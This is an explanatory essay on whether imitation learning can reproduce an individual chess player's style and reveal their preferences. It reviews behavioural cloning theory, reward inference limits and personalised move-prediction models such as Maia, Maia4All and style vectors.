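# Can imitation reproduce an individual's play style, and does it reveal what the person wants?

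## Imitation, play style and preference

Imitation learning trains a program on records of what someone did so that the program acts the same way. Most work in the field copies experts, because the aim is to do a task well. A smaller body of work copies particular people, including their habits and mistakes. Much of it uses chess, where millions of people have left a record of every move they made.

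Suppose one of those people often plays gambits, giving up a pawn early in the game to get an attack. Could a model trained on this player's games learn to offer the same gambits in similar positions? If so, could someone tell from the model whether the player likes attacking or just overestimates how often the attacks succeed?

The answer to that last question affects how a coach would respond to the same games. A coach who thought the player enjoyed attacking would look for sounder attacks, while one who thought the player had misjudged the odds would explain them and expect the sacrifices to stop.

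In real life too, a gambit could plausibly come from a taste for risk, a shrewd judgement of the opponent, a miscalculation or vanity. *Gambits* (Maharaj, Polson and Turk, 2021) defines a gambit as a move that leaves the player worse off against perfect replies and better off if the opponent goes wrong. It attributes the popularity of gambits to a taste for lopsided gambles, in which a player accepts a high risk of losing for the sake of a quick win. But it also points to people's tendency to err in complicated positions and to the psychological effect of the offer, either of which could make a gambit a sensible way of trying to win. The paper opens with a quip from the grandmaster Siegbert Tarrasch that people play gambits to get a reputation for dash and lose the game as a result.

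### Policies, rewards and planners

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, usually written π(a | s) for action a in situation s. The gambit player's policy is in effect an enormous table with an entry for each position, such as sacrificing the pawn with probability 0.4 and making a quiet move with probability 0.6. The policy describes what the player does but doesn't include the player's reasons.

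A demonstration is a recorded sequence of situations and the actions a person took in them, here one game seen from the player's side of the board. Behavioural cloning uses supervised training to turn demonstrations into a policy, a program that assigns a probability to every legal move in a position. For each recorded position, training adjusts the policy to give a higher probability to the move the player made. This requires no information about whether the move was good or what it was for.

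Describing what the player wants requires a reward function, a numerical statement of how much an agent values each outcome or action. One candidate gives the player 1 for a win, a half for a draw and 0 for a loss. Another adds a small bonus for every attacking move. The planner is the process, including its errors and biases, that turns the reward function into the policy. The gambit player's planner includes calculation, memory, hunches about opponents and anything else that goes into choosing a move.

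Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, write this relation as p(R) = π, where the planner p turns the reward function R into the policy π. The games provide evidence only about π. Suppose one player cares only about winning but overrates attacks, while another rates attacks correctly and enjoys them. The players differ in both R and p, but the values of each can be chosen so that their policies are identical.

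Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behaviour, given assumptions about how the person chooses actions. The common assumption is that people choose the best action for their goals, either always or apart from random slips. Random slips should show no consistent pattern, but the gambit player keeps making these sacrifices, so a program that allows only for random slips will tend to infer that the player values attacking. If its designer instead assumes that the player overrates attacks, the same program can infer from the same games that the player values only winning.

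### Style, skill and repertoire

Play style here means the stable ways in which one person's choices differ from those of other players of similar strength in the same situations. Lin (2025), in *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence*, a dissertation on style in video games, includes the existence of several viable choices in the definition, since a player with only one sensible move can't express much by making it. Maharaj and colleagues go further and claim that perfect play has no style, only the best move. That seems too strong, because several moves in a position may lead to the same result with best play, so two perfect players could still prefer different ones. Human players are far from perfect in any case.

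The comparison with players of similar strength helps separate individual style from skill. Beginners and experts make different mistakes, so a model can seem to have captured an individual's style when it has only captured their skill level. To check for this, researchers can start with a population model, which is trained on many players' moves and perhaps their ratings, but not their names. They can then adapt it to one person's games to make a personalised model. If the personalised model correctly predicts moves that the population model missed, the improvement may reflect that person's style.

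It is only a candidate, because the separation is rarely complete. *Matilda* (2026), a chess model that combines a player's rating with a learned list of numbers representing that player's style, places well-known grandmasters in the same region of its style space, though spread out within it. Their style numbers may therefore partly reflect elite strength as well as identity. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette, 2026), which models sixteen champions, warns that part of the difference between players of different generations may similarly come from their era, because they knew different opening theory.

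The gambit player may also be playing from memory, having learned the first ten moves of a favourite line from a book and repeating them whenever opponents allow it. Such repetition is common among top players. In the grandmaster collections used for *Mixture of Masters* (2026), about 60 per cent of repeated opening sequences came from players repeating their own earlier games. A model could memorise these sequences without being able to predict what the player would do in an unfamiliar position.

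For this reason, *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues, 2022) leaves the first ten plies (single moves by one player) out of its main measure of prediction. By ply 20, fewer than a tenth of the positions in its test games also appear in the training games. If a model still predicts the pawn sacrifice in a position the player has never faced, a memorised opening can't be the explanation. But skipping the opening also excludes the choice of the King's Gambit over something quieter, which is perhaps the most characteristic choice this player makes.

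### Four achievements that are easy to confuse

A model of the gambit player might predict the player's next move, identify the player among others, play whole games as the player would, or reveal what the player wants. Success at one of these does not guarantee success at the next, so each needs its own evidence.

Prediction is the easiest to test. Researchers hold back some of the player's games and show the model each position in them. One score is move-matching accuracy, the share of positions in which the model's most probable move is the one the person played. Another is negative log-likelihood, a prediction error that is lower when the model gave more probability to the person's move. Both scores are useful mainly for how far they improve on those of a population model at the same rating, because much of any game consists of moves almost anybody would play, such as taking back a piece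 the opponent has just captured.

Behavioural stylometry is the task of telling one person from others by their actions alone. *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style* (2022) reduces this task in chess to naming the player of a given set of games from the moves. The program must choose from a pool of candidates, so the difficulty of the test depends on who else is in the pool. If only one candidate plays the Halloween Gambit, a program may identify that player by this habit alone, without being able to choose a move.

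Playing as the person would is a stricter requirement, and it needs a closed-loop test, in which the model acts repeatedly and faces the consequences of its earlier actions. A copy that gives up the pawn must then conduct the attack, from positions that its own moves created and the real player might never have reached. Scoring a model by how often it matches the player's moves can also give a more faithful copy a lower score. Suppose the player sacrifices four times in ten in a recurring position. A model that always makes the quiet move will match the player 60 per cent of the time, although it never attacks. A model that sacrifices at exactly the player's rate, independently of what the player did in each game, will match only 52 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Sogliuzzo and colleagues object to move accuracy on much the same grounds, that it penalises ordinary human variation.

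So the evidence for this achievement has to come from patterns across many games: how often the copy offers the pawn, which openings it reaches, and how its games end. Hanna (2026), in *Amadeus*, runs the two kinds of test separately, because good models of two individuals may not produce a good model of the games between them. The study first measures how well each model predicts its own player. It then has the models play one another and compares their openings and results with those of real games between the same people.

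Predicting a person's actions is not enough to reveal what the person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann begin with a learner that already has the complete policy. It can predict every action, so more observation would teach it nothing, but it still has to divide the policy into a goal and a way of pursuing that goal. Lin makes the same point about style, noting that players with different beliefs and preferences can behave identically when the situation leaves them little choice, and players with the same preferences can behave differently.

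Three kinds of evidence bear on this question. Mathematical results establish which reward functions are compatible with a given policy. Experiments in which the researchers know the goal beforehand test whether a method recovers it. Other studies compare inferred preferences with people's stated preferences. For example, a researcher could show the gambit player proof that the sacrifice loses and ask about it. A player who answers "I know, but I enjoy it" gives information that a list of moves lacks, though people also say such things to save face.

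### What games make easy and what they hide

Chess is well suited to studying play style and preference. Hanna notes that its actions are discrete and completely observable, its rules are fixed, and the same people play repeatedly. It also provides an amount of data that is hard to match elsewhere. McIlroy-Young and colleagues built their main set of models from people who had each played at least 20,000 games on Lichess, a free online platform. At thirty moves a game, that is at least 600,000 decisions per person. Ratings let researchers hold skill roughly constant, and Maharaj and colleagues add that the stakes vary naturally, from casual online games to national championships.

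Chess also makes it possible to measure mistakes. Engines, programs that play far better than any human, can estimate how much a given sacrifice weakens a player's position. *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (2020) points out, however, that even the best engines cannot determine the optimal move in the large majority of positions. That study therefore compares professionals with a weakened engine of roughly human strength as well as with a very strong one. Still, in hardly any other human activity can people's decisions be checked against a program that is so much better at it than they are.

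But this measure works only because everyone agrees that the object of chess is to win. A researcher who labels a move a blunder has assumed that the player was trying to win. That is usually a safe assumption, but people also play to enjoy themselves, to try out an idea or to secure the draw that wins a tournament. Careers and friendships have no rules that define winning, so researchers cannot set aside a person's mistakes and infer the goal from the remaining choices. A method that infers goals well in chess may therefore rely on an agreed objective that is often missing elsewhere.

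The players with the most recorded games are also unusual. The main study by McIlroy-Young and colleagues required a steady rating as well as a large number of games. Someone who has played 20,000 games without much change in strength probably has more settled habits than most players, so results from this group may overstate how well the methods work in general.

### Watching people to learn what they value

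These distinctions matter most for value learning, the proposal that machines should learn human values by watching people. Its best-known advocate is Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he argues that people can seldom write down their objectives completely and correctly outside artificial settings such as chess. He proposes that machines pursue human preferences while remaining uncertain what those preferences are, and that they treat human behaviour as the "ultimate source of information" about them. Inverse reinforcement learning is one of the main tools for inferring preferences from behaviour.

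A good enough copy would suffice if a machine only had to do what a person would have done, but the proposal requires more. Armstrong and Mindermann note that researchers often prefer a learned reward function to a copied policy when a machine must outperform people or work in new surroundings. In both cases, the machine has to distinguish the behaviour that served the person's goals from the errors. An assistant that mistook the gambit player's miscalculations for a preference would keep setting up losing attacks as if the player wanted them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), a critique of equating values with preferences, observes that advocates of the preference-based approach, including Russell, already acknowledge how difficult it is to infer preferences from behaviour.

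The preferences in question also extend far beyond a game. In the Preposterous Universe podcast interview *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans*, Russell explains that "preferences" covers how a person would like the whole future to unfold, and that people are often unsure of this themselves. His example is a school leaver choosing between coal mining and librarianship, who cannot yet know how either would feel. The choice is therefore weak evidence of what that person would want after trying both.

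People infer purposes from behaviour all the time, and they are mostly right. In an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Russell gives the example of a person who presses buttons at a cash machine and takes the money. Onlookers think the person is withdrawing cash, until they notice a film camera and realise they have been watching an actor.

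## What copying one person's actions can recover in principle

A program that clones behaviour only has to predict the next action, whereas the onlookers at the cash machine had to guess at a purpose. Statistical theory describes fairly precisely how well such a program can do. Given unlimited games and a model flexible enough to represent any policy, a copy would offer the gambit exactly as often as the player does in every position the player reaches. Real copies fall short of this, and the theory helps explain how.

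### The cloning objective

Behavioural cloning usually picks the policy π that minimises the log loss,

Σ log(1 / π(a | s)),

where the sum runs over every recorded position s, and a is the move the player made there. This is the negative log-likelihood, which here guides training instead of scoring a finished model. A move to which the model gave probability 1 adds nothing to the sum, while a move it rated at one in a thousand adds a lot.

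Suppose the player keeps reaching the same position and sacrifices there 40 per cent of the time. A model that gives the sacrifice probability q has an average log loss of −0.4 ln q − 0.6 ln(1 − q). This is 0.98 when q is 0.1, 0.69 when q is 0.5, and lowest, at 0.67, when q is 0.4, the player's true rate. Statisticians call a loss "proper" if it is lowest at the true probabilities, and *On Experiments* (2025) notes that log loss is proper for any finite set of outcomes. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) points out that a model minimises log loss on a finite record by playing each action at the rate the demonstrator played it in each recorded situation. As the record grows, those rates settle on the person's own probabilities.

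*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) extends this to whole sequences of actions. It shows that the policy with the lowest log loss also makes the recorded games as a whole most likely. If the model can represent the player's policy, the copy's games converge on those the player would produce. The theorem doesn't require the player to be skilled, so the copy also learns the player's blunders.

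Those blunders are hard to leave out. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a demonstrator who follows a good policy but does something else with a fixed probability at each step. Cloning reproduces the errors along with the good policy. To match the error-free policy from recordings alone, a learner may need a number of demonstrations that grows exponentially with the length of the task, even if it knows how often the errors occur and what form they take. One reason may be that complete games without an error are rare in the records. A player who errs on one move in ten gets through only about 1.5 per cent of forty-move games without an error.

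### What knowing the player adds

A personalised model has one piece of information that a population model lacks: who is playing. Under log loss, the best possible gain from it is

H(A | S) − H(A | S, P) = I(A; P | S),

where A is the action, S the situation and P the player. H is entropy, the lowest average loss that any predictor with the given information could achieve. The right-hand side is the conditional mutual information between action and identity given the situation. In words, it measures how much the player's name tells you about the next move when you can already see the board. Jiao, Courtade and colleagues (2014), in *Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information*, derive this identity in general form. They also prove that, when there are at least three possible actions, it is the only such measure of benefit (up to a scaling factor) that stays the same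 when someone re-encodes the actions without losing relevant information.

Suppose two players reach a position equally often, and one offers a gambit there 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent. If we don't know who is playing, the best prediction is a 50 per cent chance of the gambit, which leaves one bit of uncertainty. Knowing the player reduces this to about 0.47 bits, a gain of 0.53 bits. There is no gain in a position where both players would take back a piece. If only one position in twenty resembles the first and the rest resemble the second, the average gain is under 0.03 bits per move. A small average gain can therefore hide a strong habit that shows in few positions.

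The gain also depends on what the situation S includes. If S includes the player's rating, the gain leaves out whatever the rating already predicts, which brings it closer to style as distinct from skill. The position can also identify the player. If the board shows a line that only one person in the pool ever enters, a population model trained on that pool is already a model of that person, so the name adds no information.

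The identity applies to ideal predictors. If the population model is poor, a measured improvement can exceed the value the identity gives, because training on one person's actions may correct the model's general errors as well as fit it to that person.

### Why scarce data makes people look ordinary

Most people have played far too few games to approach the ideal, so a personalised model has to borrow from the population. Suppose players in general choose a certain sacrifice 10 per cent of the time and the gambit player chooses it 80 per cent of the time. One simple method treats the population's habit as if it were 50 earlier observations of this player, 5 of them sacrifices. After 10 real observations, 8 of them sacrifices, the estimate is

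(5 + 8) / (50 + 10) ≈ 22 per cent.

After 1,000 real observations, 800 of them sacrifices, it is

(5 + 800) / (50 + 1,000) ≈ 77 per cent.

The first copy sacrifices about twice as often as the average player and about a quarter as often as the real one. Statisticians call this pull towards the average shrinkage, and it improves the estimate for most players, because ten observations can easily mislead. But counting the population as 50 observations assumes that most players' true rates lie within about four percentage points of 10 per cent. This assumption has little effect on the copy of a player whose rate is 12 per cent, but it removes most of what is unusual about a player at 80 per cent. When data is scarce, a copy therefore understates the player's most distinctive habits.

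Personalised neural networks are often pulled towards other players' behaviour in a similar way, though they don't count imaginary observations. McIlroy-Young and colleagues start their personalised models from Maia, a population model of players at a given rating. Starting from random numbers instead made predictions markedly worse, even with thousands of games per person. Omi, Caccia and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale*, rely more heavily on other players. To add a new chess player, they freeze the whole network and learn only 256 numbers, which set the mix of "skills" that the network learned from other players. This lets them work from 100 games, though the number a copy needs in practice varies greatly with the method. But the copy can't reproduce a habit that no mixture of those skills can express, however many games the player supplies.

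### Positions the player never reached

More games don't help with situations that never arise. If every opponent declines the gambit, the record doesn't show how the player would attack after an opponent accepted it. Rajaraman and colleagues base one of their impossibility results on such gaps, because a learner with no further assumptions can only act arbitrarily in a situation absent from the record.

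Their analysis treats every situation as separate, but a neural network uses the same parameters for all positions, so training on one changes its predictions in others that resemble it. This makes it possible to copy a chess player even though most middlegame positions are new. The copy's moves in those positions are extrapolations, partly from the player's other games and partly from other people's. Log loss weights each position by how often it occurs, so a habit that shows up once in 500 moves has little influence on training.

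### Inputs the copy does not see

The "situation" in the formula includes only what the model receives as input. Hanna's model receives the current board, the seven before it and both players' ratings. It doesn't receive the clock, the player's mood or anything the player knows about the opponent beyond their rating.

Suppose the gambit player sacrifices 80 per cent of the time against opponents who are known to panic, and never against anyone else. If half of all opponents panic, the best copy without this knowledge will sacrifice 40 per cent of the time against everybody, which reproduces the player's overall rate but not the player's judgement about when to sacrifice. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) sets a similar target for a learner that lacks some of the demonstrator's information, which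 is the demonstrator's policy averaged over the missing information, given whatever the earlier steps reveal about it. In some cases the missing information doesn't matter. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) uses a diagram of what influences what to give an exact test for whether imitation is feasible when learner and demonstrator observe different things.

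Giving the model more history might help, since the opponent's earlier moves may show signs of panic, but the history also contains the copy's own moves, which can mislead the model. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) tests this with a task in which one of five options is correct throughout an episode. The demonstrator knows which one, while the learner gets only unreliable feedback after each choice. Under some settings, the cloned policy picks an option at random and keeps repeating it, so it is right in only a fifth of episodes, even after 2,000 steps. It does this because the earlier choices in its training data came from someone who knew the answer, and it gives its own choices the same weight.

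A chess copy could fail in the same way if it happened to sacrifice material against a calm defender. In the records, a sacrifice is a sign that the player expected the opponent to panic, so the copy would keep attacking as if this defender were likely to panic. A mood that concerns only the player does less harm, because a copy that starts boldly by chance and stays bold has still reproduced one of the player's bold days.

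Extra inputs can also lead to causal confusion, in which a model relies on something that accompanies an action instead of what causes it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. A clone whose input includes the dashboard can predict the driver's braking well from the light. It fails when it drives the car itself, because the light stays off until the clone brakes.

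They produced the effect in the video game Pong by displaying the previous action as a small number on the screen. With the number visible, the clone predicted held-out demonstrations better but scored lower when it played. They also cite driving experiments in a realistic video game, where a clone given the car's recent path predicted the demonstrator better than a clone without it but covered only about half the distance. More recently, *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) induces the same problem in a simulated two-armed robot by adding six irrelevant cubes that keep the same colours and positions throughout training.

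A chess model that receives earlier positions could similarly learn that attacking moves tend to follow attacking moves, without learning what in the current position prompts them. Testing on held-out games wouldn't reveal this, because the real player made all the earlier moves in those games.

### Errors that compound

Even a small error can matter once the copy acts, because it may lead to a situation that the player would never have entered, where the copy is more likely to err again. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the classical bound:

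J(copy) ≤ J(person) + T²ε.

J is the expected total cost of acting over a horizon of T steps, each costing between 0 and 1, and ε is the copy's error rate in the situations that the person encounters. In some tasks the extra cost does grow with T².

Rajaraman and colleagues informally derive how a copy's errors add up. If the copy has probability ε of making its first error at each step, that error comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). If the copy never recovers, every later step is also wrong. With an error rate of 1 per cent, it gets about 7 of 40 moves wrong on average, compared with 0.4 if each error affected only its own move. Over 80 moves it gets about 25 wrong, so doubling the number of moves more than triples the number of errors.

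Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The copy acts, the demonstrator says what they would have done in the situations it reached, and the copy trains again with those answers added to the data. This works only when the demonstrator is available to answer, which rules out a dead champion or the player behind an anonymous online account.

Foster and colleagues show, however, that the copy's shortfall need not grow with the square of the horizon if cloning uses log loss and the model can represent the demonstrator's policy and uses the same parameters at every step, as chess networks do. The classical argument multiplies up the average error per step, whereas log loss controls the chance of any disagreement over a whole game. Copy and person follow the same path until they first disagree. So if the person always makes the same choice in the same position, that chance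 is the same whichever of them is choosing the moves, and the recordings are a fair test of it. For such a person, the shortfall grows at most in proportion to the horizon, and doesn't grow at all if the total reward available stays fixed however long the task lasts. In tests with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the shortfall did not grow significantly with the horizon.

People don't always make the same choice in the same situation. When a demonstrator's choices are partly random and penalties add up at each step, the number of demonstrations needed can still grow with the square of the number of steps. Growth is only linear if no single action changes the expected outcome by much, so that mistakes are recoverable. Halving the error also takes about four times as many games, instead of twice as many for a consistent player. A chess result counts only once, so longer games needn't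 make a copy's results less faithful. But the copy's departures from the player's habits add up over the moves, so a longer game can contain more of them.

These guarantees also depend on the model being able to represent the person. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that log-loss cloning can otherwise get worse as the horizon grows, even if the model could have represented a good approximation. The paper gives missing information as one reason a model may be unable to represent the person. A model that lacks the gambit player's private knowledge of opponents could therefore make less precise predictions at each move and also accumulate errors over a game. Errors can grow even faster with continuous controls such as steering. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that,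 for a broad class of cloning methods, they can grow exponentially with the horizon.

### Sampling or the most probable move

A model trained to copy a player gives a probability for each move, and someone has to decide how to choose moves from those probabilities. If the copy always plays the most probable move, it never makes a sacrifice that the player makes 40 per cent of the time, and it always makes one that the player makes 60 per cent of the time. Choosing moves at random according to the model's probabilities keeps both rates. This matters because variety can be part of a player's style, as when a player switches openings to stay unpredictable.

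The choice also affects strength. Programmers often control it with a setting called temperature. At 1, the program uses the model's probabilities unchanged, and near 0 it almost always takes the top move. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained a chess model only on games by players rated up to 1,000. At a temperature of 0.001, it played at a rating of about 1,500. The model had learned an average of many players, and taking its top move worked like a majority vote, which removed errors only a few of them would make. They also prove that a model trained on one person who errs at random can outperform that person, given unlimited data covering every situation. A low-temperature copy of one person may therefore play better than that person and so imitate them less accurately.

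Sampling has a drawback too, because it sometimes selects the model's mistakes. If the model gives 2 per cent of its probability at each move to moves the person would never play, about 55 per cent of forty-move games will contain at least one of them. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) found that its chess models differed by only about 30 rating points when they played their most probable moves but by about 670 when they sampled. The models that concentrated their probability on fewer moves did better.

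Designers sometimes compromise. Hanna samples from the model's five most probable moves after using Stockfish, a strong chess engine, to reduce the probability of the weaker ones. A move that the engine rates a full pawn worse than the best of the five keeps only about 14 per cent of its weight relative to that best move. If a player offers the gambit 40 per cent of the time, but the engine rates it a full pawn worse than the quiet move, the copy would offer it only about 8 per cent of the time, because the filter makes deliberate sacrifices less likely as well as blunders.

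## Predicting an individual's moves from chess records

Whether a copy samples its moves or always picks the top one matters only when it plays. Move-matching accuracy, the usual test of prediction, uses only the top move. McIlroy-Young and colleagues measured it for 400 Lichess players. They expected individual differences to be too small for a personal model to do much better than a model of players in general.

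### One network per player

The researchers started with Maia, which has nine versions, each trained on players at one rating level from 1100 to 1900. For each player, they copied the 1900 version and continued training it on that person's games. They called the result Transfer Maia. They let training change every layer, because holding some layers fixed made predictions worse. Which version they started from hardly mattered, even for players rated well below 1900, so the personal games seem to have overridden most of what Maia had learned about its original rating level.

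The 400 players had average ratings between 1000 and 2000, and the games were blitz, with three to eight minutes a side. Each network trained on 80 per cent of its player's games and faced a test on another 10 per cent. After the first ten plies, the personal networks matched 4 to 5 percentage points more moves than the version of Maia nearest to the player's rating. The researchers also tried the method on players with shorter records:

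| Games played (minimum) | Nearest Maia | Transfer Maia | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52.7% | 49.7% | −3.0 |
| 5,000 | 53.2% | 55.0% | +1.8 |
| 10,000 | 52.8% | 55.6% | +2.8 |
| 20,000 | 52.4% | 56.4% | +4.0 |
| 30,000 | 52.0% | 56.7% | +4.7 |
| 40,000 | 52.8% | 58.0% | +5.2 |

With 1,000 games, the personal network did worse than Maia, probably because it overfitted the small sample. This is the opposite of shrinkage, where the copy stays too close to the population. The networks were often trained on far fewer games than the first column suggests, with a median of about 2,400 in the 5,000-game group and 13,100 in the 40,000-game group.

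Memorised positions can't explain the gain. By ply 30, only 0.02 per cent of the test positions had appeared in training, and the personal networks still led by a clear margin. The extra training also hadn't simply made Maia better at predicting everyone, because the personal networks predicted other people's moves less well than Maia did. The habits lasted too, as the networks predicted each player's set-aside games from December 2020, roughly a year after the typical training game, slightly better than the ordinary test games.

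The team also sorted moves by how much they reduced the player's estimated chance of winning. Maia and the personal networks both predicted good moves better than bad ones, but the personal networks were more accurate than Maia for moves of every quality, including serious blunders. A coach could look for blunders that the personal network rates as likely and Maia rates as unlikely. The player is prone to these mistakes but similar players mostly avoid them, which suggests the player could learn to avoid them too. This search might well find the gambit player's unsound sacrifices, but it wouldn't show whether the player had misjudged them or enjoyed them.

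### A shared network with a personal mixture

Most people will never play enough games for this method to work. Tang, Jiao and colleagues note in *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) that fewer than 1 per cent of Lichess players have played 5,000 games, which would take a typical person about 1,000 hours. The obvious remedy is to learn what many players have in common by training on their games together.

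Omi and colleagues did this by training a larger version of Maia on 244 million games by 47,864 players. This base model receives the board, but not the player's name or rating. They then froze it and added adapters, which are small adjustments to the numbers in a layer. If a layer multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights W, the adapted layer computes

(W + ABᵀ)x,

where A and B are thin matrices with far fewer entries than W. Each adapted layer has 32 adapters, which all the players share. Only the mixture is personal:

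A = Σ αᵢAᵢ and B = Σ αᵢBᵢ,

where αᵢ is the player's weight on adapter i, and the weights add up to 1. The method divides each layer into eight parts and mixes the adapters separately for each part, which is where the 256 numbers per player come from. Together they form the player's style vector.

Training adjusts the adapters and the style vectors together, using every player's games. For example, if thousands of players like to exchange queens early, their games can shape a shared adapter, and each player needs only a suitable weight on it.

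With the style vectors, move-prediction accuracy across the 47,864 players rose from 54.4 to 59.0 per cent, and accuracy for individual players ranged from 45 to 69 per cent. In a direct comparison, the shared network came within a percentage point of separately trained personal networks. It needed about 13 seconds of computing per player, compared with about 20 minutes for a separate network.

The method also worked in Rocket League, a video game in which players drive cars to play football. The model predicts eight controls at once, including steering, throttle and jump, and a prediction counts as correct only if all eight are right. Style vectors for 2,000 players, with 100 games each, raised accuracy from 53.1 to 56.1 per cent. The model makes ten predictions a second, and players probably keep many of the controls steady for longer than a tenth of a second, which would make it easier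 to score above half despite the 1,944 possible combinations of controls.

Since the base model doesn't receive ratings, part of the 4.6-point gain in chess probably comes from learning how strong each player is. Another of the team's experiments supports this. For each of 100 pairs of players, they moved the weaker player's vector towards the stronger player's in small steps and had the resulting models play the stronger player's model. The adjusted models' win rate rose roughly linearly until the two sides were about even, so the vectors contain skill as well as style.

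The vectors are also stable across different sets of a player's games. The researchers split each of 50 players' games into batches and learned a vector from each batch. Vectors from the same player were far more alike than vectors from different players, although differences in playing strength would also contribute to that.

The researchers can also edit a style vector, which they call style steering. Stockfish contains hand-written formulas for features of a position, such as the danger to a king. The researchers found players whose models scored unusually high on one of these features, averaged their style vectors and subtracted the average vector of the whole population. They can add this difference to any player's vector. When they added it to the vectors of 2,000 random players, the chosen feature increased and the others changed only modestly.

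In principle, someone could use this to make a copy of the gambit player attack more, or less. But the researchers measured the change with the same kind of formula they had used to find the direction, so they showed only that they can shift a score. They didn't show that the edited copy plays as the same person would in a bolder mood.

### Starting from similar players

Tang and colleagues wanted a method that works with about 20 games. They began with Maia-2, a single network that covers all skill levels. It sorts players' ratings into eleven bands, each with an embedding, a list of numbers that adjusts the network's predictions. Their method, Maia4All, adapts Maia-2 to individual players in two stages.

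In the first stage, they chose the most active players in each band as prototypes and gave each prototype a separate embedding, which started as a copy of the band's. They then retrained the whole network on the prototypes' games. This training made Maia-2, which previously had to distinguish only eleven groups, respond to differences between individuals.

The second stage adds a new player. Another network estimates from the player's moves which prototypes the player resembles. The new player's embedding starts as a weighted average of the closest prototypes' embeddings, and training on the player's own games then adjusts only that embedding. Recognising a resemblance is easier than predicting a move, so even a few games can provide a useful starting point.

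With 20 games, accuracy rose from 51.4 to 53.2 per cent. Both stages contributed to the gain. Accuracy reached only 51.9 per cent when an embedding was tuned for each player without the prototype stage, and 52.5 per cent when the retrained network was used with a starting point based on the player's rating alone.

Increasing the data to 500 games raised accuracy only to about 53.7 per cent, a surprisingly small gain. One embedding may be too small to hold much more information about a person. When the researchers trained the whole network as well as the embedding, accuracy improved slightly with 500 games but fell with 20.

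Tang and colleagues describe Maia4All as 250 times more data-efficient than Transfer Maia, because it achieves a comparable gain from 20 games instead of 5,000. The saving is clearly large, but the exact ratio is uncertain. Players in the 5,000-game group had a median of about 2,400 games in training, and the earlier study tested nothing between that group and the 1,000-game group. The "new" players in the Maia4All test also had long records, which the researchers cut short. Real newcomers may be harder to model if their play is still changing quickly.

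It would be tempting to rank the methods by their gains, but the studies measured different things:

| Study | Games per person | What the baseline model receives | Baseline | Personalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McIlroy-Young and colleagues | at least 40,000 played | board; version chosen by rating | 52.8% | 58.0% |
| Omi and colleagues, chess | median 3,479 | board | 54.4% | 59.0% |
| Omi and colleagues, Rocket League | 100 | state of the game | 53.1% | 56.1% |
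| Tang and colleagues | about 20 | board and rating band | 51.4% | 53.2% |

The most important difference is whether the baseline is given players' ratings. If it isn't, the personal model can improve on it by learning a player's skill as well as their style. The network sizes and groups of players also differ. Tang and colleagues tested equal numbers of players from every rating band and left out positions in which either side had less than 30 seconds, when moves are more erratic. Comparing the 4.6 points in the second row with the 1.8 in the last therefore doesn't show which method captures more of how a person plays.

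### Grandmasters

People most want to copy famous players, but personalising models to them has proved harder. McIlroy-Young and colleagues made preliminary attempts with grandmasters and didn't get the same gains. They suggest that the strongest players tend to choose nearly optimal moves, which ordinary engines already predict well. Tang and colleagues' results hint at the same pattern at lower ratings. Given about 2,500 games per player and starting from ratings alone, their method beat Maia-2 by 2.2 points for players rated up to 1600 and by 1.1 points for those above 2000.

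Sogliuzzo and colleagues modelled sixteen elite players of the twentieth century, including Capablanca, Fischer and Kasparov. They froze Maia-2 and learned one embedding per player, starting from the embedding for its top rating band. Average accuracy in predicting moves rose from 45.0 to 45.5 per cent. Accuracy rose by 1.4 percentage points for Alekhine but fell slightly for Capablanca, Korchnoi and Larsen.

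The small gain for elite players may be due to the method as much as to a lack of individual style. Tang and colleagues had tried essentially the same procedure on ordinary Lichess players, tuning an embedding in Maia-2 without the prototype stage, and the gain was also about half a point.

*Mixture of Masters* used a different approach and found a larger gain. Its main aim is a stronger chess program that combines several grandmasters. It starts from a language model that reads games as text and trains ten copies, each on the moves of a different modern grandmaster. The players include Carlsen, Caruana and Nakamura, with between about 1,200 and 11,000 games for each. Average accuracy in predicting moves from unseen games rose from 46.3 to 48.3 per cent.

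Some of that gain could come from learning how grandmasters play in general. The other grandmasters' models averaged 46.6 per cent on the same player's games, so general grandmaster training accounts for about 0.3 of the 2 points, and the remaining 1.7 seem specific to the player. But two of the ten models gained 0.3 points or less, and one of those did slightly worse on its own player than the other models did on average.

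Measured by negative log-likelihood, each model also assigned higher probability to its own player's moves than to those of the other nine players. The difference was largest in the opening, as expected since players prepare and repeat favourite lines, but it persisted through the middlegame and endgame.

The same study surveyed 50 people, mainly competitors at a 2025 university tournament in Bologna, along with arbiters and other experts. Eighty per cent agreed that professionals can be recognised by their moves. When asked what makes a player recognisable, 88 per cent chose a leaning towards attack or defence, 68 per cent handling of risk and 60 per cent openings. Only 36 per cent chose decisions between objectively equal moves, although style would be easiest to separate from skill in those decisions. Some respondents objected that today's top players are too versatile to recognise.

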